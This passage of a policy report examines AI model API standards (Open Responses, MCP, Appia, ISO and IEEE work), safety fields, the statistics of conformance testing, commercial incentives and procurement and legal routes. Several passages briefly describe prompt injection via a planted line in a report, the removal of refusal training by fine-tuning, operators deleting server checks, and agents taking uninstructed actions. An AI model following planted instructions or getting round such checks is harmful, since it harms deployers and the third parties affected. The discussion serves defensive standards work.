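Even in X.509, compatibility has sometimes taken priority over strict enforcement. The internet's rules for certificates require issuers to mark the limit on names as critical, but some widely used software couldn't process it, so the industry's rules for website certificates allowed issuers to mark it as non-critical. More people could then use the certificates, but the limit had no effect in software that didn't support it.

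Providers could also abuse the marking by applying it to commercial features, which would make requests written for one company fail everywhere else. The steering committee of Open Responses could prevent this by keeping a short list of extensions that providers are allowed to mark as critical. A good test for including an extension would be whether ignoring it could cause harm, which is Bradner's condition for using the word MUST.

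### Images, sound and new versions

Safety fields designed for text may fail when the content is an image or a recording. Open Responses lets users send text, images, audio and video, while a model's message is normally text. It defines input and output content separately so that providers can add new kinds of output, such as images, without changing the rules for input.

A text filter can't detect a threat in a voice message or an instruction in a photograph. If a harmless caption accompanies a harmful picture, the filter might check only the caption and report no hazard. OpenAI's moderation results include a field that lists the input types to which each category applied. A shared format should make that field compulsory, because a report of no hazard has little value if nobody knows what the filter examined.

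Models that accept the same format also differ in the kinds of content they support. Modular, a company that makes software for running models, warns that many open models behind an Anthropic-compatible API don't support images or documents, so deployers have to check what each model supports before they switch.

Upgrading to a newer model can break safeguards even when both models come from the same company. Several of Anthropic's latest models, including Claude Opus 5.5, reject requests that force the model to call a tool. If a chat app forces its model to call `check_age` before every answer, its requests would fail after an upgrade to one of these models. Anthropic's documentation advises developers to use "auto" instead, which would make the app work again but could let the model skip the age check. Running the check in the app's own code would be safer.

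A new role for messages can cause similar trouble. Newer builds of Claude Code send system messages in the middle of a conversation, which Anthropic supports on nine models. These requests failed on servers running vLLM, a program for self-hosted models. Syraxius, a vLLM contributor, traced the fault to a check that accepted only user and assistant messages. Anyone fixing this has to decide how much authority to give the new messages. If the server treated them as user messages, the requests would work, but the deployer's instructions would lose their priority.

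Dates or version numbers would make such changes easier to manage. Google's sample request has a header with the date of the API revision it was written for. If Open Responses had a similar header, a server could return an error for revisions it didn't support instead of possibly misinterpreting a new field or role.

### Models that people run themselves

Someone who downloads an open-weight model chooses the program that runs it, the template that turns messages into tokens, and what gets filtered and logged. A voluntary specification can't prevent them from deleting checks in serving software such as vLLM, whose code is public, or from bypassing the API and giving text directly to the model.

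| Requirement | Who enforces it | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| The reply names the model | The operator's server | Write a false name |
| The server blocks forbidden tool calls | The operator's server | Delete the check |
| The model refuses to help build a weapon | The model's training | Weaken it by training the model further |
| The email account allows only drafts | The email service | Nothing, without wider permission |

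For self-hosted models, refusal training is more durable than a server rule because it is part of the file that people download, but further training on a modest number of examples can remove many refusals. Watermarks that software adds during token selection are weaker still, since the operator can use other software.

Rules are most robust when whoever enforces them controls something the operator needs. A model on a home computer can write a thousand emails, but it can't send them through a company's account that permits only drafts. Banks, data owners and cloud services can set similar limits without knowing which model is making the request. Such limits don't help when the text itself is harmful, such as instructions for making a poison.

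Many people who run their own models are not trying to evade safety requirements. A hospital, for example, may do so to avoid sending patient records to another company. It would benefit from software with filters, logging and tool checks switched on by default, and from a shared format that let it use the same settings with every model. For these operators, good defaults may improve safety more than strict rules would.

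An operator may also need to prove to others which safeguards are running. In hardware attestation, a chip computes a hash of the software loaded on a machine and signs the hash with a key built into the chip. A customer can then compare it with the hash of an approved version. On 25 August 2026, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that it had received TRACE, an open specification for this kind of evidence. AMD, Intel, Microsoft, the security company OPAQUE and the research institute TII developed it.

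A hospital could use such evidence to show a regulator that its server runs an approved filter. The evidence would identify the software but wouldn't prove that the filter works well. It also helps only when someone demands it, and a person who generates malware at home has no customer or regulator to satisfy.

### What a conformance test can establish

The Open Responses compliance suite checks only whether replies fit the schema, so a false, rude or dangerous reply can pass.

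Server rules are harder to test from outside. Suppose a tester forbids `send_email` and then asks the model a thousand times to send an email. Even one returned call to `send_email` shows that the server has broken the rule. But if none comes back, the server may have blocked the calls, or the model may never have attempted one.

A provider's own engineers can avoid this problem by replacing the model with a script, and providers could offer outsiders a similar dummy model. A single trial would be nearly conclusive if the dummy went through the same software as the real models. A dishonest provider could run the dummy through stricter software, so an auditor would still need to inspect the server.

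Routers are easier to test. An engineer can put a fake provider behind the router, send a request with every safety field filled in, and compare it with what arrives. This test could reveal all the losses in the earlier table without running a model. Open Responses could publish a set of these test requests, including some with developer messages in unusual places.

### How many trials a behaviour rule needs

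Behaviour rules can be tested only by sampling, so Scotti and colleagues recommend statistical tests that bound how often a model fails.

The calculation is simple when a test finds no failures. Let p be the chance that the model fails on one trial. The chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this chance to 5 per cent:

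(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05

For small p, the solution is approximately p = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This value of p is the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate.

| Trials with no failures | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in ten million requests at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
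| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 |

Passing 30,000 trials can't rule out a thousand failures in ten million requests, though the model may be far better than that bound and the true number could be zero. A company may accept that risk if each failure is a rude email, but the test is far too small if each failure is a dangerous drug dose.

One failure in 30,000 trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 6,300. The tester would then need about 47,000 trials in total, with no further failures, to bring the bound back to 1 in 10,000.

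Someone also has to judge the answers. A person spending one minute on each would need 500 hours to read 30,000 answers, so testers often use another model as the judge. If that model detects only half of the failures and finds none in n trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/(0.5n), or about 1 in 5,000 for 30,000 trials. The judge's error rate therefore belongs in the test report.

The trials also have to be independent. If a tester writes 30 scenarios and rewords each a thousand times, the model may treat all the versions of a scenario alike. The 30,000 prompts would then provide little more evidence than 30 independent trials, with a bound of about one in ten. The prompts should also resemble real use, because a model that is safe with short English questions may fail with long documents in Polish.

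Scotti and colleagues would also use measured error rates to calculate how a whole application behaves. Suppose the sales app calls a model three times to produce one report, and each call has an independent 1 per cent chance of error. About 3 per cent of reports would then contain at least one error. This figure is a better guide for a deployer than the model's score alone, but its accuracy depends on the measured error rates being accurate and the errors being independent.

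### Attackers and updates

The bound assumes that the test prompts are a random sample of the prompts the model will get, but an attacker's prompts aren't random. Suppose one wording in a million makes a model reveal confidential data every time. A test with 30,000 random wordings has only a 3 per cent chance of including that wording. An attacker who finds it can use it repeatedly and post it online.

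Repeated attempts can succeed even without special wording. If each attempt has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of success, 10,000 attempts give a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. Limits on the number of requests and reliable user identifiers would make this harder, so server rules can partly compensate for the model's imperfect behaviour.

A random sample therefore measures accidents well but resistance to attack poorly. Reports on attack testing are more informative when they state how many skilled people tried, how long they had, what access they had and how often they succeeded. These results still depend on the testers' skill, and a better attacker may later succeed where they failed.

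A clean result applies only to one version of a model with particular instructions, filters and settings. Once the provider retrains the model, the old trials give no bound for the new version, even if the update was meant to improve something unrelated. A provider that updated its model monthly would need 360,000 trials a year to maintain a bound of 1 in 10,000.

Help Net Security's *Audits for AI systems that keep changing* (2026) describes a specification from ETSI, a European standards body, that treats such changes as normal. Its assessments can start on a schedule or after an event, such as a model update or a drop in performance. Software gathers evidence, including logs and test results, compares it with set thresholds and updates the system's conformity status. The provider can assess itself or give outside auditors access to the reports.

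Automatic retesting would make it harder for a certificate to remain in use after the model it describes has changed. A shared format would make retesting less work, because testers could send the same requests to several providers and compare the results. Testers should keep a copy of each request as the provider received it. If a router moved the developer's message to the start for one model but not for another, the test would partly measure the effect of that change rather than differences between the models.

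### Shared test descriptions and the Appia Foundation

Test results are hard to compare if each laboratory describes its tests differently. MLCommons addressed this with a template for describing safety tests, which it released with version 0.5 of its safety benchmark. The template only standardises how tests are documented, so it doesn't define the messages sent to a model.

A test specification has three parts. The first gives the test's identifier, its purpose, and the hazards, languages and types of content it covers. The second describes the data, including the expected inputs and outputs and the people who rated them. The third explains how to run the test and score the answers. A specification can also include a revision history, since tests change over time.

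For the false sales summary, such a document might specify English reports with a planted instruction as the input, an accurate summary as the correct output, and a comparison of the figures as the scoring method. To support a claim about failure rates, the published result should also include the number of trials, the exact model version and the API settings. Another laboratory could then repeat the test, although a public description makes it easier for a developer to train a model to pass that particular test.

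The Appia Foundation plans to do something similar for whole products. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced it on 17 June 2026 with thirteen initial members, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Arm, Mastercard and Siemens, but not Anthropic. Appia will write public specifications that turn existing standards and laws into criteria an assessor can check. The specifications will have two layers, one containing requirements and guidance and the other helping assessors test against them.

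Clubic's *Comment la fondation Appia (ARM, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft...) compte imposer ses règles* gives the example of a recruitment tool. One company supplies the language model, another adapts it to evaluate applicants, a contractor connects it to the employer's records, and the employer configures it. The Appia foundation wants each company to provide evidence for its own part. Companies further along the chain could reuse that evidence without repeating the assessment. One of Appia's groups is working on the EU's AI Act.

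Evidence about formats and servers should be easy to reuse. If an assessor has confirmed that a provider's server blocks forbidden tool calls, every deployer on that server can use the result. Evidence about a model's behaviour is harder to reuse. A provider might test its model on 30,000 general questions and find no discrimination, but the recruitment company will add its own instructions and feed in real CVs. The provider's questions don't represent that use, so the recruitment company needs to run its own tests.

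OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists details that an evaluation of an advanced model should disclose, including the system tested, its access to tools, the methods used to draw out its abilities, the resources available and the checks on the results. If Appia's specifications required these details, a deployer could better judge whether a provider's evidence applies to the deployer's product. The June announcement sets out plans, so how useful the criteria are will depend on how precise the specifications are.

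Appia's members include OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, which know how their systems work and can supply evidence that outsiders can't. But they will also help write the criteria for judging their own products, as Clubic points out. Appia plans an advisory board with members from universities, governments and civil society. The board could identify a weak test, but Appia's members could still adopt it if the board could only give advice.

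## Commercial reasons to adopt or resist a common standard

A common format makes it easier for customers to switch providers, so a provider can win customers from its rivals more easily but also lose its own. Economists have studied this conflict since the 1980s, mostly in the telephone and computer industries. Their work explains fairly well why AI companies quickly agreed on a way to connect models to tools but still keep their own formats for calling the models. It also suggests that companies will find it harder to agree on a safety field than on a format, unless the field earns or saves them at least as much as it costs.

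### Switching costs and network effects

A switching cost is what a customer must spend to change supplier. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the maker of the sales app pays its provider $100,000 a month and a rival would charge 10 per cent less. Switching would require $40,000 of programming, because the rival's messages have different fields, and $20,000 of testing with the new model. At a saving of $10,000 a month, the maker would recover this in six months. If a common format cut the programming to $5,000, it would take two and a half months. The testing cost would remain in any real case, because a new model can behave differently even when it accepts the same messages.

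A product has a network effect when it becomes more valuable as more people use it or compatible products. A popular message format, for example, has more software libraries and routers that support it and more programmers who already know it. In *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (1985), Katz and Shapiro found that firms with large networks or good reputations tend to oppose compatibility, even when it would benefit society, while firms with small networks tend to favour it.

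Katz and Shapiro also analysed adapters, which one firm can build without the other's consent. Anthropic's compatibility layer is one such adapter. It lets OpenAI's customers try Claude without rewriting much of their code, but they need Anthropic's own format to get all of Claude's features.

The firm whose format others copy also benefits because its customers don't have to change anything and it can release new features in its own API while its rivals are still implementing the old ones.

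### Two firms choosing a format

Suppose two providers must each choose between format A, which the first designed, and format B, which the second designed. Each cell of the table gives the first provider's profit, then the second's. The numbers are illustrative.

| | Second firm uses A | Second firm uses B |
|---|---|---|
| First firm uses A | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |
| First firm uses B | 1, 1 | 2, 3 |

Both firms earn more if they use the same format, whether A or B, than if they use different ones. Once both use A, the second firm would earn 1 instead of 2 if it alone went back to B, so it stays with A. Likewise, if both use B, the first firm has no reason to go back to A alone. Either format is therefore stable once both firms have chosen it, whether or not it is the better design.

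Each firm has to guess what the other will do before it chooses. If the second firm believes that the first will use A with probability p, adopting A is worth 2p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + p to it on average, and keeping B is worth 1p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − 2p. The second firm should therefore adopt A only if p is above two-thirds. A is the better choice for the first firm if it sees more than a one-third chance that the second will join.

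A firm can make its rivals think its format is more likely to become the standard by committing to it early and in public. OpenAI hardly needed to do this, because so many companies had already copied its API.

A later move from A to B would raise the second firm's payoff by 1 and lower the first firm's by 1, even before counting the cost of rewriting software, so the first firm would resist. An industry can even stay with an old standard that every firm would like to replace. *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (Farrell and Saloner, 1985) shows that this can happen when firms are unsure of each other's preferences and each waits for another to move first. In the paper's model, firms that share the same preferences and know it do not get stuck. Safety features are therefore worth putting into the first version of a format, when firms have to write the software anyway.

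### A safety field that neither firm adopts alone

Now suppose the two firms share a format and are deciding whether to add a safety field that reports the result of an output filter. Again using illustrative numbers, running the filter costs the adopter 2, and each adoption gives each firm a benefit of 1.5, perhaps because fewer scandals make the public more willing to use AI.

| | Second firm adopts | Second firm leaves it out |
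|---|---|---|
| First firm adopts | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 |
| First firm leaves it out | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

Suppose each firm that adopts the field pays 2 and brings both firms a benefit of 1.5. If both adopt it, each gains 1. But each firm does better by leaving it out, because it then gets 1.5 instead of 1 if the other adopts, and 0 instead of −0.5 if the other doesn't. Both firms therefore leave it out and gain nothing, which economists call a prisoner's dilemma. With ten firms, each adoption would benefit the industry far more, but the calculation for any single firm would be the same.

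Firms can settle the choice between formats A and B at a meeting, because no firm wants to leave a common format once everyone uses it. A meeting achieves less for the safety field, because each firm could agree to the field and then save money by returning it empty. Somebody would have to check the replies and penalise the firms that cheated.

### When a safety field pays for itself

A firm loses only 0.5 by adopting the field, so a private benefit larger than 0.5 would change its decision. Customers could supply that benefit. Suppose some banks will buy only from providers that have the field, and their business is worth 1 to each such provider. A firm would then gain by adopting the field even if no other firm did.

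The banks might also insist on a backup provider with the same field, in which case the firms earn the extra 1 only if both adopt. Each firm then earns 2 when both adopt and would fall to 1.5 by dropping the field, so neither has a reason to drop it. But a firm that adopts alone still loses 0.5, so it is also stable for neither to adopt. The dilemma has become a coordination problem like the choice between A and B, and a standard can solve it by letting each firm know that the other will adopt.

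There are some signs of such demand. Mazin Gilbert, who directs the Agentic AI Foundation (2026), said in October that its members were asking how agents authenticate, how others can verify their actions, and who is accountable for them. As the head of a membership body, Gilbert has an incentive to describe its work as urgent. Still, the questions suggest more demand for identity fields and logs than for refusal labels or filter results.

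Some firms would profit directly from a safety field. GoDaddy, which sells domain names, said in a May announcement by the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) that agents need a verifiable identity tied to a real organisation. A standard that used domain names to identify agents would bring GoDaddy business.

Lower liability is a less certain benefit. If courts treated tool limits as evidence of reasonable care, a provider with such limits could expect to pay less in damages. But recorded safety ratings can also help the person who sues. If a provider's filter rated a message as almost certainly harmful and the provider delivered it anyway, the rating could be used as evidence against the provider, so its lawyers might prefer a format with no field for it. Liability therefore gives firms a reason to adopt a safety field only where the law rewards them for keeping the record or penalises them for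 not having it.

Safety fields that also make software more reliable are the easiest to adopt. Examples include the tool restriction in Open Responses, a common code for blocked requests, and request identifiers, which help engineers find bugs. A compulsory output filter lacks this advantage, uses computing power, and sometimes blocks good answers.

Shared software can also encourage adoption by lowering its cost. If free code reduced the cost of the field from 2 to 1.4, each firm would adopt it because its own benefit of 1.5 would exceed the cost.

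### Why rivals adopted MCP

Anthropic released MCP as its own format in November 2024, and competitors adopted it within months. OpenAI announced its support in March 2025, and Google, Microsoft and AWS followed. According to AI Central's newsletter article *MCP*, linking ten AI applications to a hundred tools could require a thousand separate connections without a shared protocol. With MCP, each application and each tool has to implement the protocol only once, for a total of 110 implementations.

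Downloads of MCP servers grew from about 100,000 to more than 8 million by April 2025, according to AI Central. Download counts can include automated installations, so they are only a rough guide to usage.

AI Central argues that competitors could adopt Anthropic's openly licensed protocol without giving Anthropic an advantage, and that their adoption cancelled any lead Anthropic might have gained. OpenAI accepted the smaller benefit of sharing a rival's standard instead of holding out for the larger benefit of having its own adopted.

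Model providers probably also have a stronger commercial reason to support MCP than Open Responses. Tools complement a model by making it more valuable to its users, for example by letting it read a calendar. MCP makes tools easier to connect, which helps everyone who sells a model, whereas Open Responses makes the models that providers sell easier to replace. This would explain why Open Responses has mainly attracted firms that host, route or run other companies' models. OpenAI, which designed the format, is an exception.

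Companies adopted MCP because it saved work, and safety doesn't seem to have driven the decision. AI Central acknowledges that early versions had security limitations, and the NSA was still criticising the protocol's security in May 2026.

### Donations and membership of the AAIF

Four companies, including OpenAI, contributed projects to the AAIF in October 2026. Anthropic contributed Agent Skills, a format for packaging instructions and scripts that agents can load when they need them. Hugging Face contributed OpenEnv, a framework for the environments in which developers train agents, and Alibaba contributed OpenSandbox, which runs agents' code in isolation.

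All four donated formats or software that they had created or helped to create. A company can make such a donation out of self-interest. It gives up formal control, but rivals become less afraid of depending on a competitor, so its format is more likely to become the common one. The company also keeps much of the benefit of having designed it.

The Agentic AI Foundation's announcement quotes an employee from each of the four companies. They mention openness, useful context for agents and simple interfaces, but not safety. OpenSandbox could still improve safety, because isolation limits the damage an agent can do. Developers also want sandboxes for training and testing, which gives the project a commercial purpose.

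The foundation's growth is harder to interpret. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) reported 146 members in February and had 305 by October. The table combines the foundation's listed fees with the new members in its next three quarterly announcements.

| Level | Fee if new to the Linux Foundation | Joined after February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum, limited to eight | $370,000 | None |
| Gold | $220,000 | 14 |
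| Silver | $10,000 to $95,000, depending on size | 93 |
| Associate, without a vote | Not comparable | 51 |

The eight Platinum members are AWS, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to NinjaTech AI, another member. Each appoints one person to the technical committee that reviews proposals for new projects, the Agentic AI Foundation said early in 2026. Open Responses has its own committee, which decides the project's content.

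The Gold members include large customers of AI companies, such as JPMorgan Chase and the Royal Bank of Canada, which can use their membership to ask for safety fields if they want them. NIST, Consumer Reports and the US Army are Associates, so the organisations most likely to represent the public have no vote or board seat.

Even the highest membership fee is small compared with the cost of rebuilding an API that thousands of customers use. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft joined at the top level but kept their own formats. Membership is therefore good evidence that a company wants to influence shared standards, but weak evidence that it will replace its own format with one.

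### Features and outputs that providers protect

Providers compete partly by offering features that a common format lacks, such as a special filter or a cheaper way to store prompts. Each of these features that a deployer uses makes it harder to switch providers. Open Responses permits such features.

A fair argument for this freedom is that a provider that spends millions on a better filter may not recover the money if its rivals can match it at once. But if they can't match it, only that provider's customers get the protection. A standard could reasonably fix the name and meaning of the field and let providers compete on how well their filters work. Deployers could then compare filters without rewriting their apps.

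Providers also worry about distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another. Raw reasoning traces and token probabilities are especially useful for this, so providers have a reason to keep both out of the compulsory part of a common format. A common format would also let someone distilling models collect answers from several providers with one program.

Contracts are one of the main defences. AI Central's *Access Revoked* reports that Anthropic's commercial terms prohibit customers from using its models to build competing AI systems. In June 2025 Anthropic restricted access to Claude in the coding tool Windsurf amid reports that OpenAI might buy Windsurf. Two months later Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access after discovering that OpenAI employees had used Claude for internal benchmarking before a major launch.

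Commercial and safety interests partly coincide on user identification. A reliable user identifier would help a provider notice someone collecting outputs to train a model, as well as someone seeking help with malware. Providers may be willing to pay for an identity field to detect that kind of data collection even when they wouldn't pay for one to detect malware requests.

### OpenAI's decision to cut off Cursor

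Cursor is a coding tool that lets programmers choose among models from several developers. SpaceX, which also owns the AI developer xAI, bought it for $60 billion in August 2026. Two weeks later OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November and would not provide future ones, including Astra.

OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* said the company could not be confident that SpaceX would respect OpenAI's terms of service. OpenAI claimed that Twitter had broken an earlier contract after Elon Musk bought it, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. According to AI Central, Musk admitted that xAI had used OpenAI's models to generate training data, which he called an industry standard. Cursor's contract allowed OpenAI to cancel for a limited time after a change of ownership.

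OpenAI would still have been free to stop answering Cursor's requests even if they had followed the Open Responses format perfectly. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*, pointed out that Europe's rules on switching cloud services protect customers who leave a provider, but not those whose provider stops serving them.

Cursor was well placed to survive losing access to OpenAI's models. Its chief executive, Michael Truell, put OpenAI's share of user traffic at about 5 per cent, but said Cursor had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure". IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* reported that programmers could still use their own OpenAI keys or go through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud. This would have preserved access to the models but not the whole product, because several of Cursor's most convenient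 features depended on access through Cursor itself (Popular AI, 2026, *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off*).

OpenAI sells a coding tool, Codex, that competes with Cursor. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) concluded that model providers were now using access to their models to compete. IDC expected models and coding tools to become more tightly integrated, leaving less room for products that work with every provider.

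OpenAI did not carry out the threat and instead extended Cursor's access when the deadline came. On 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which by then had renamed Cursor as Grok Build. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reported that the agreement gave Grok Build access to the GPT-6 models and included stronger protections on the use of OpenAI's models and their outputs.

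The companies have not published these protections. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* repeated TechCrunch's speculation that OpenAI wanted more revenue before going public and that SpaceX hoped to rent computing capacity to it. The threat may have led to real safeguards, or the two companies may have found that they needed each other. Either way, a deployer with a common format can replace a lost supplier more cheaply, but only a contract or a law can oblige a supplier to stay.

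### Competition law, patents and copyright

Competitors who agree on message fields usually have a good defence under competition law, because customers benefit from compatibility. They risk breaking that law when they use a standard to exclude a rival. In 1980, makers of steel electrical conduit in the United States filled a meeting of a fire-safety association with supporters, and the meeting voted 394 to 390 against approving plastic conduit. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988, in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head*, that Allied Tube, one of those makers, had no immunity from antitrust law. An AI standards committee could face a similar case if it required a safety field that only its members' servers could fill. Agreeing to refuse the same customers would also be riskier for providers than agreeing on a code that reports a refusal.

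Patents could make a safety field expensive to implement. A company might hold the patent on the only practical method of producing a required watermark and charge everyone who used it. Standards bodies often ask participants to license such patents for free or on reasonable terms, but this doesn't bind a patent owner who never took part.

Copyright is a smaller worry. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that Google's copying of about 11,500 lines of Java API code for Android was fair use. The court didn't decide whether copyright protects such code, and fair use depends on the facts of each case. A company that copied a rival's API without permission would probably have a strong defence, but an open licence gives it more certainty without a fee.

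### Whether easier switching rewards weak safeguards

The strongest commercial objection to a common format is that it could make safety worse. A deployer loses business when a model refuses a legitimate request, but the harm from a dangerous answer often falls on other people. Suppose one provider refuses 2 per cent of legitimate requests, and another, with weaker safeguards, refuses 0.5 per cent. An app with a million legitimate requests a month would avoid 15,000 refusals by moving to the second provider. High switching costs might keep the deployer with the first. With a common format, the deployer could switch by changing one line of code, or a router could do so automatically, which would give the first provider a reason to relax its safeguards.

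One reply is that making it hard to switch providers also protects careless ones. A bank whose provider leaked confidential figures could leave much sooner if it didn't have to rewrite its software. Common labels for refusals would also make wrongful refusals easier to count, so a provider could compete by making its filter more accurate instead of more permissive. And if every provider had to meet the same minimum safety requirements, none could win customers by dropping below them.

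This reply is convincing when the deployer suffers from the provider's mistakes, as the bank does. It is much weaker for fraud or malware, because the victims have no contract with the provider or the deployer and can't take their business elsewhere. A voluntary minimum would not help them much, since a provider could leave the standard and advertise fewer refusals. Without a mandatory minimum, a common format would probably make deployers safer and outsiders somewhat less safe.

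## How standards bodies, buyers and legislators could require safety fields

An engineering project can add a safety field to a message format within weeks, but only a customer or a government can penalise a provider that leaves it out. Formal standards bodies are much slower and can't penalise anyone either, though laws and contracts often refer to their documents. So far, few of those documents cover the messages that apps exchange with models.

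### An identifier for incidents

Suppose someone proposes a compulsory field called `incident_id`. In an ordinary reply its value is null. When the provider's server blocks a forbidden tool call, it puts an incident code in the field, and the deployer and any router copy that code into their logs. If a sales app emails figures to an outsider and nobody notices for a week, the deployer reports the request identifier to the provider, which opens an incident and attaches one code to every request involved. An investigator can then find all the records with a single search. A request identifier isn't enough for this, because one incident may involve hundreds of requests and several companies.

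Engineers could test the field by sending a forbidden call through a dummy model and checking that a code comes back. Agreeing on what counts as an incident is harder. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's policies or controls. A near-miss is an event that stopped short of this but created a foreseeable risk of it.

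Under that definition, an agent that follows a prompt injection has acted on an attacker's instruction, so the misdirected email would not count as a control incident if a planted line in the sales report caused it. It could still count as a cybersecurity incident. The distinction makes sense for agencies worried about agents acting on their own, but a field that used only this definition would stay empty in one of the most common kinds of failure. The agencies also left a shared severity score to future work, so for now each company has to devise its own scale.

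### Adding the field through an industry project

In Open Responses, a provider could first offer the field as an extension, `acme:incident_id`. Once several providers used it, the steering committee could vote to add it to the core specification.

Open Responses published its first revision 14 weeks after its launch, so a few months is a realistic estimate for adding a safety field once the main contributors agree. A provider that ignored the new field could no longer truthfully claim to comply with the specification. It could still sell the same model through the same API, and would face no other penalty unless its customers cared about compliance.

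### Adding it through ISO and IEC

ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies, run a joint subcommittee on AI called JTC 1/SC 42. Its members are national delegations. A new standard goes through roughly these steps:

1. A national body proposes the project. Two-thirds of the participating members that vote must approve it, and in a committee of this size at least five must offer experts.
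2. A working group writes a draft and revises it in response to national comments.
3. National bodies vote on the draft for twelve weeks. It needs two-thirds of the participating members' votes, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against it.
4. ISO and IEC publish the standard, sometimes after another vote on the final text.

Each country has one vote. SC 42 had 39 participating members in August 2024, according to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024). If all 39 voted without abstaining and no other country took part, ten votes against would block a draft. Developing a standard usually takes about three years, and committees typically revise it every five, although they may start sooner. Firms face no penalty for ignoring a finished standard unless a law or contract refers to it.

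JTC 1 has a faster route that lets certain organisations submit a finished specification directly for a vote by national bodies. An affiliate of the Linux Foundation used it for SPDX, a format for listing the components of a program, which became an ISO/IEC standard in 2021. Open Responses also belongs to the Linux Foundation, so it could probably take the same route. The national bodies would save years of drafting but have less influence over a text that others had already written and put into use.

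### Formal work on model interfaces

P3394, a project at the IEEE, the engineers' association, is the closest to a formal standard for model APIs. The scope of the proposed *Standard for Large Language Model Agent Interface* includes API syntax, the handling of chains of thought, and authorisation for plugins. The IEEE approved the project in September 2023 and still listed it as active in November 2026, but had not published a standard. Padget (2025), a participant, wrote in March 2025 that the group was developing a reference implementation, a working example of the software.

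Two other IEEE drafts are narrower. P3507 would define API inputs and outputs for models in cars, and P3945.2 would define a secure and auditable way for industrial agents to access tools and data. Both fit Yoo's expectation that each industry will have its own standard.

Ecma International, an industry association best known for the standard behind JavaScript, has finished a standard for messages between AI agents, or between a person and an agent. Its *Natural Language Interaction Protocol (NLIP)* (2025) defines a core format that can carry text, structured data, binary files and locations. Ecma's *Natural Language Interaction Protocol* (2026) lists four companion standards, three for sending the messages over different kinds of connection and one containing security profiles. NLIP would suit Maria's agent when it negotiates with a supplier's agent, but it doesn't replace the format the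 sales app uses to call its model.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, approved *Framework and requirements for the foundation model platform* (F.748.43, 2025). The document covers the platforms on which firms prepare data and train, deliver and run models for multimedia. Its table of contents includes monitoring but has no heading for message formats or safety.

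In February 2026, NIST launched a programme on agents that supports industry-led standards, open protocols, and research on security and identity (NIST, *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*). Booth (2026) discusses identity in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. NIST holds meetings and looks for gaps, then writes voluntary guidelines for industry bodies (NIST, *AI Agent Standards Initiative*, 2026). Such a guideline could help a proposal for `incident_id`, but NIST would leave the vote on it to others.

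| Work | Status | Content relevant to safety |
|---|---|---|
| Ecma's NLIP (ECMA-430 to 434) | Published December 2025 | Security profiles |
| ITU-T F.748.43 | In force since March 2025 | Monitoring of platforms |
| ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 | 31 AI standards published by August 2024, 35 in development | Risk management, robustness of neural networks |
| IEEE P3394 | Draft | Authentication and authorisation |
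| IEEE P3507 | Draft | Testing and evaluation |
| IEEE P3945.2 | Draft | Secure and auditable access to tools |
| NIST's initiative | Programme, not a standard | Agent security and identity |

### Purchasing rules

A large buyer can require a safety field without a vote by a standards body or legislature. A health ministry could require an `incident_id` field in its next tender, ask bidders for a test report, and reserve the right to end the contract if the field disappears. This might take a few months. A provider that refused would lose the ministry's business but could still sell to other buyers.

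Public buyers in the EU who name a standard in a tender generally have to accept equivalent solutions. The tender should therefore describe what the identifier must do, such as link the records of all the companies involved, and give Open Responses as one way to do it.

The United States tried something similar with software components in 2021, when the government published seven minimum data fields for a "software bill of materials", a list of what a program contains, and accepted three formats for it, including SPDX. Suppliers knew which facts to provide and could choose how to encode them. The White House budget office later let each agency decide whether to ask for the list, which made the rule much weaker. Rules like this work best when many buyers apply them, because a supplier can turn down one small contract more easily than it can give up a whole government's business.

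### Laws that refer to standards

A law applies even to providers that no large buyer deals with, but it takes longer. In the EU, the Parliament and the member states' governments must both approve it. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and it will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Companies that break its rules on high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover, according to Mondaq's legal guide *EU AI Act*.

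Lawmakers can put the technical detail in the rule itself or leave it to a standard, as China has done. Its mandatory national standard GB 45438-2025, in force since 1 September 2025, requires generated files to carry metadata that marks them as AI-generated, names the provider and gives the content a number. These fields are attached to files rather than API replies, but they show that a government can make a small machine-readable identifier compulsory.

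The EU usually states the duty in law and leaves the method to a harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The process has four main steps:

1. The Commission asks the bodies CEN and CENELEC for a standard that covers particular legal requirements.
2. Their experts draft it, and national members vote, with the votes of larger countries counting for more.
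3. The Commission checks the text and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.
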